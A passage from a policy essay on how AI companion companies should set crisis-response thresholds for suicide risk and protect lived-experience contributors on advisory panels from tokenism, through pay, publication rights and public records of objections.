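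The panel might also set different thresholds for different remedies, and require the strongest evidence before anyone calls a relative or the police. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Many of the others may need help too, but sending police to all hundred would frighten many who were not going to die, and some might never confide in anyone again.

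Legislators should set the minimum duties because neither a company nor a panel of volunteers can bind the whole industry. These duties might include advance notice before a company withdraws a model and a ban on discouraging users from spending time with other people. Beyond that minimum, adults could choose their own limits. Daniel might ask for a reminder when he has not mentioned a friend for two weeks, and Ruth might turn such reminders off.

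All this could take years, so clinicians' emergency rules should apply in the meantime. A company could also use a provisional threshold, as long as it publicly labeled it provisional and said when the panel would decide.

### Protecting contributors from co-optation

Even a well-designed panel could end up appearing to endorse decisions it did not make. Mad in America's *A Glossary for Reimagining Mental Health Ethics, From ‘Tokenism’ to ‘Justice’* describes a chapter in which eight survivors, clinicians and researchers, led by Elena Demke, write that tokenistic participation is "hardly anything else than another version of 'without us'". After the English dispute over recovery, affected users would have good reason to ask for some written protections before they started.

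They should receive the same hourly rate as the clinicians on the panel. Otherwise only people with spare time and money can afford to stay, and the company may discount unpaid members' advice. The money should come from a fund that the company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome vote. Organizers would also need to check how payments affect welfare benefits, a problem that limited what the VOICE team could pay.

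Contributors should have the right to publish their findings, including a minority report, without the company's approval. They could agree to keep other users' private information and details of security systems confidential, but they should remain free to disclose that they objected to a definition. The public learned from press reports that OpenAI's well-being council had opposed the company's plan for erotic conversations.

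The company should also have to answer each objection in a public record that states what the contributors asked for, what the company decided and why. If Ruth objected that rerouting made her less willing to mention her voices, the company would have to produce evidence that the benefit outweighed this effect, change the rule, or admit that it had no evidence. Reporting only that it had "consulted people with lived experience" would not be enough.

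Such a record has to protect people who speak about suicide or psychosis. The Partnership on AI workshop let participants use what they heard, but not attribute it to a person or an organization without consent. This probably helped people speak frankly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies rejected a request from people with lived experience. A numbered list of anonymous objections would protect the speakers' privacy and still let outsiders see how each company responded.

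These protections would make a company's refusal to accept a definition visible, which could help a legislator, a court or a journalist challenge it, but they would not force the company to accept the definition. Affected users would need a veto to block a decision, like the one disabled contributors held over DisaBench's categories of harm but also covering thresholds and remedies. A company is unlikely to grant such a veto unless the law requires it.
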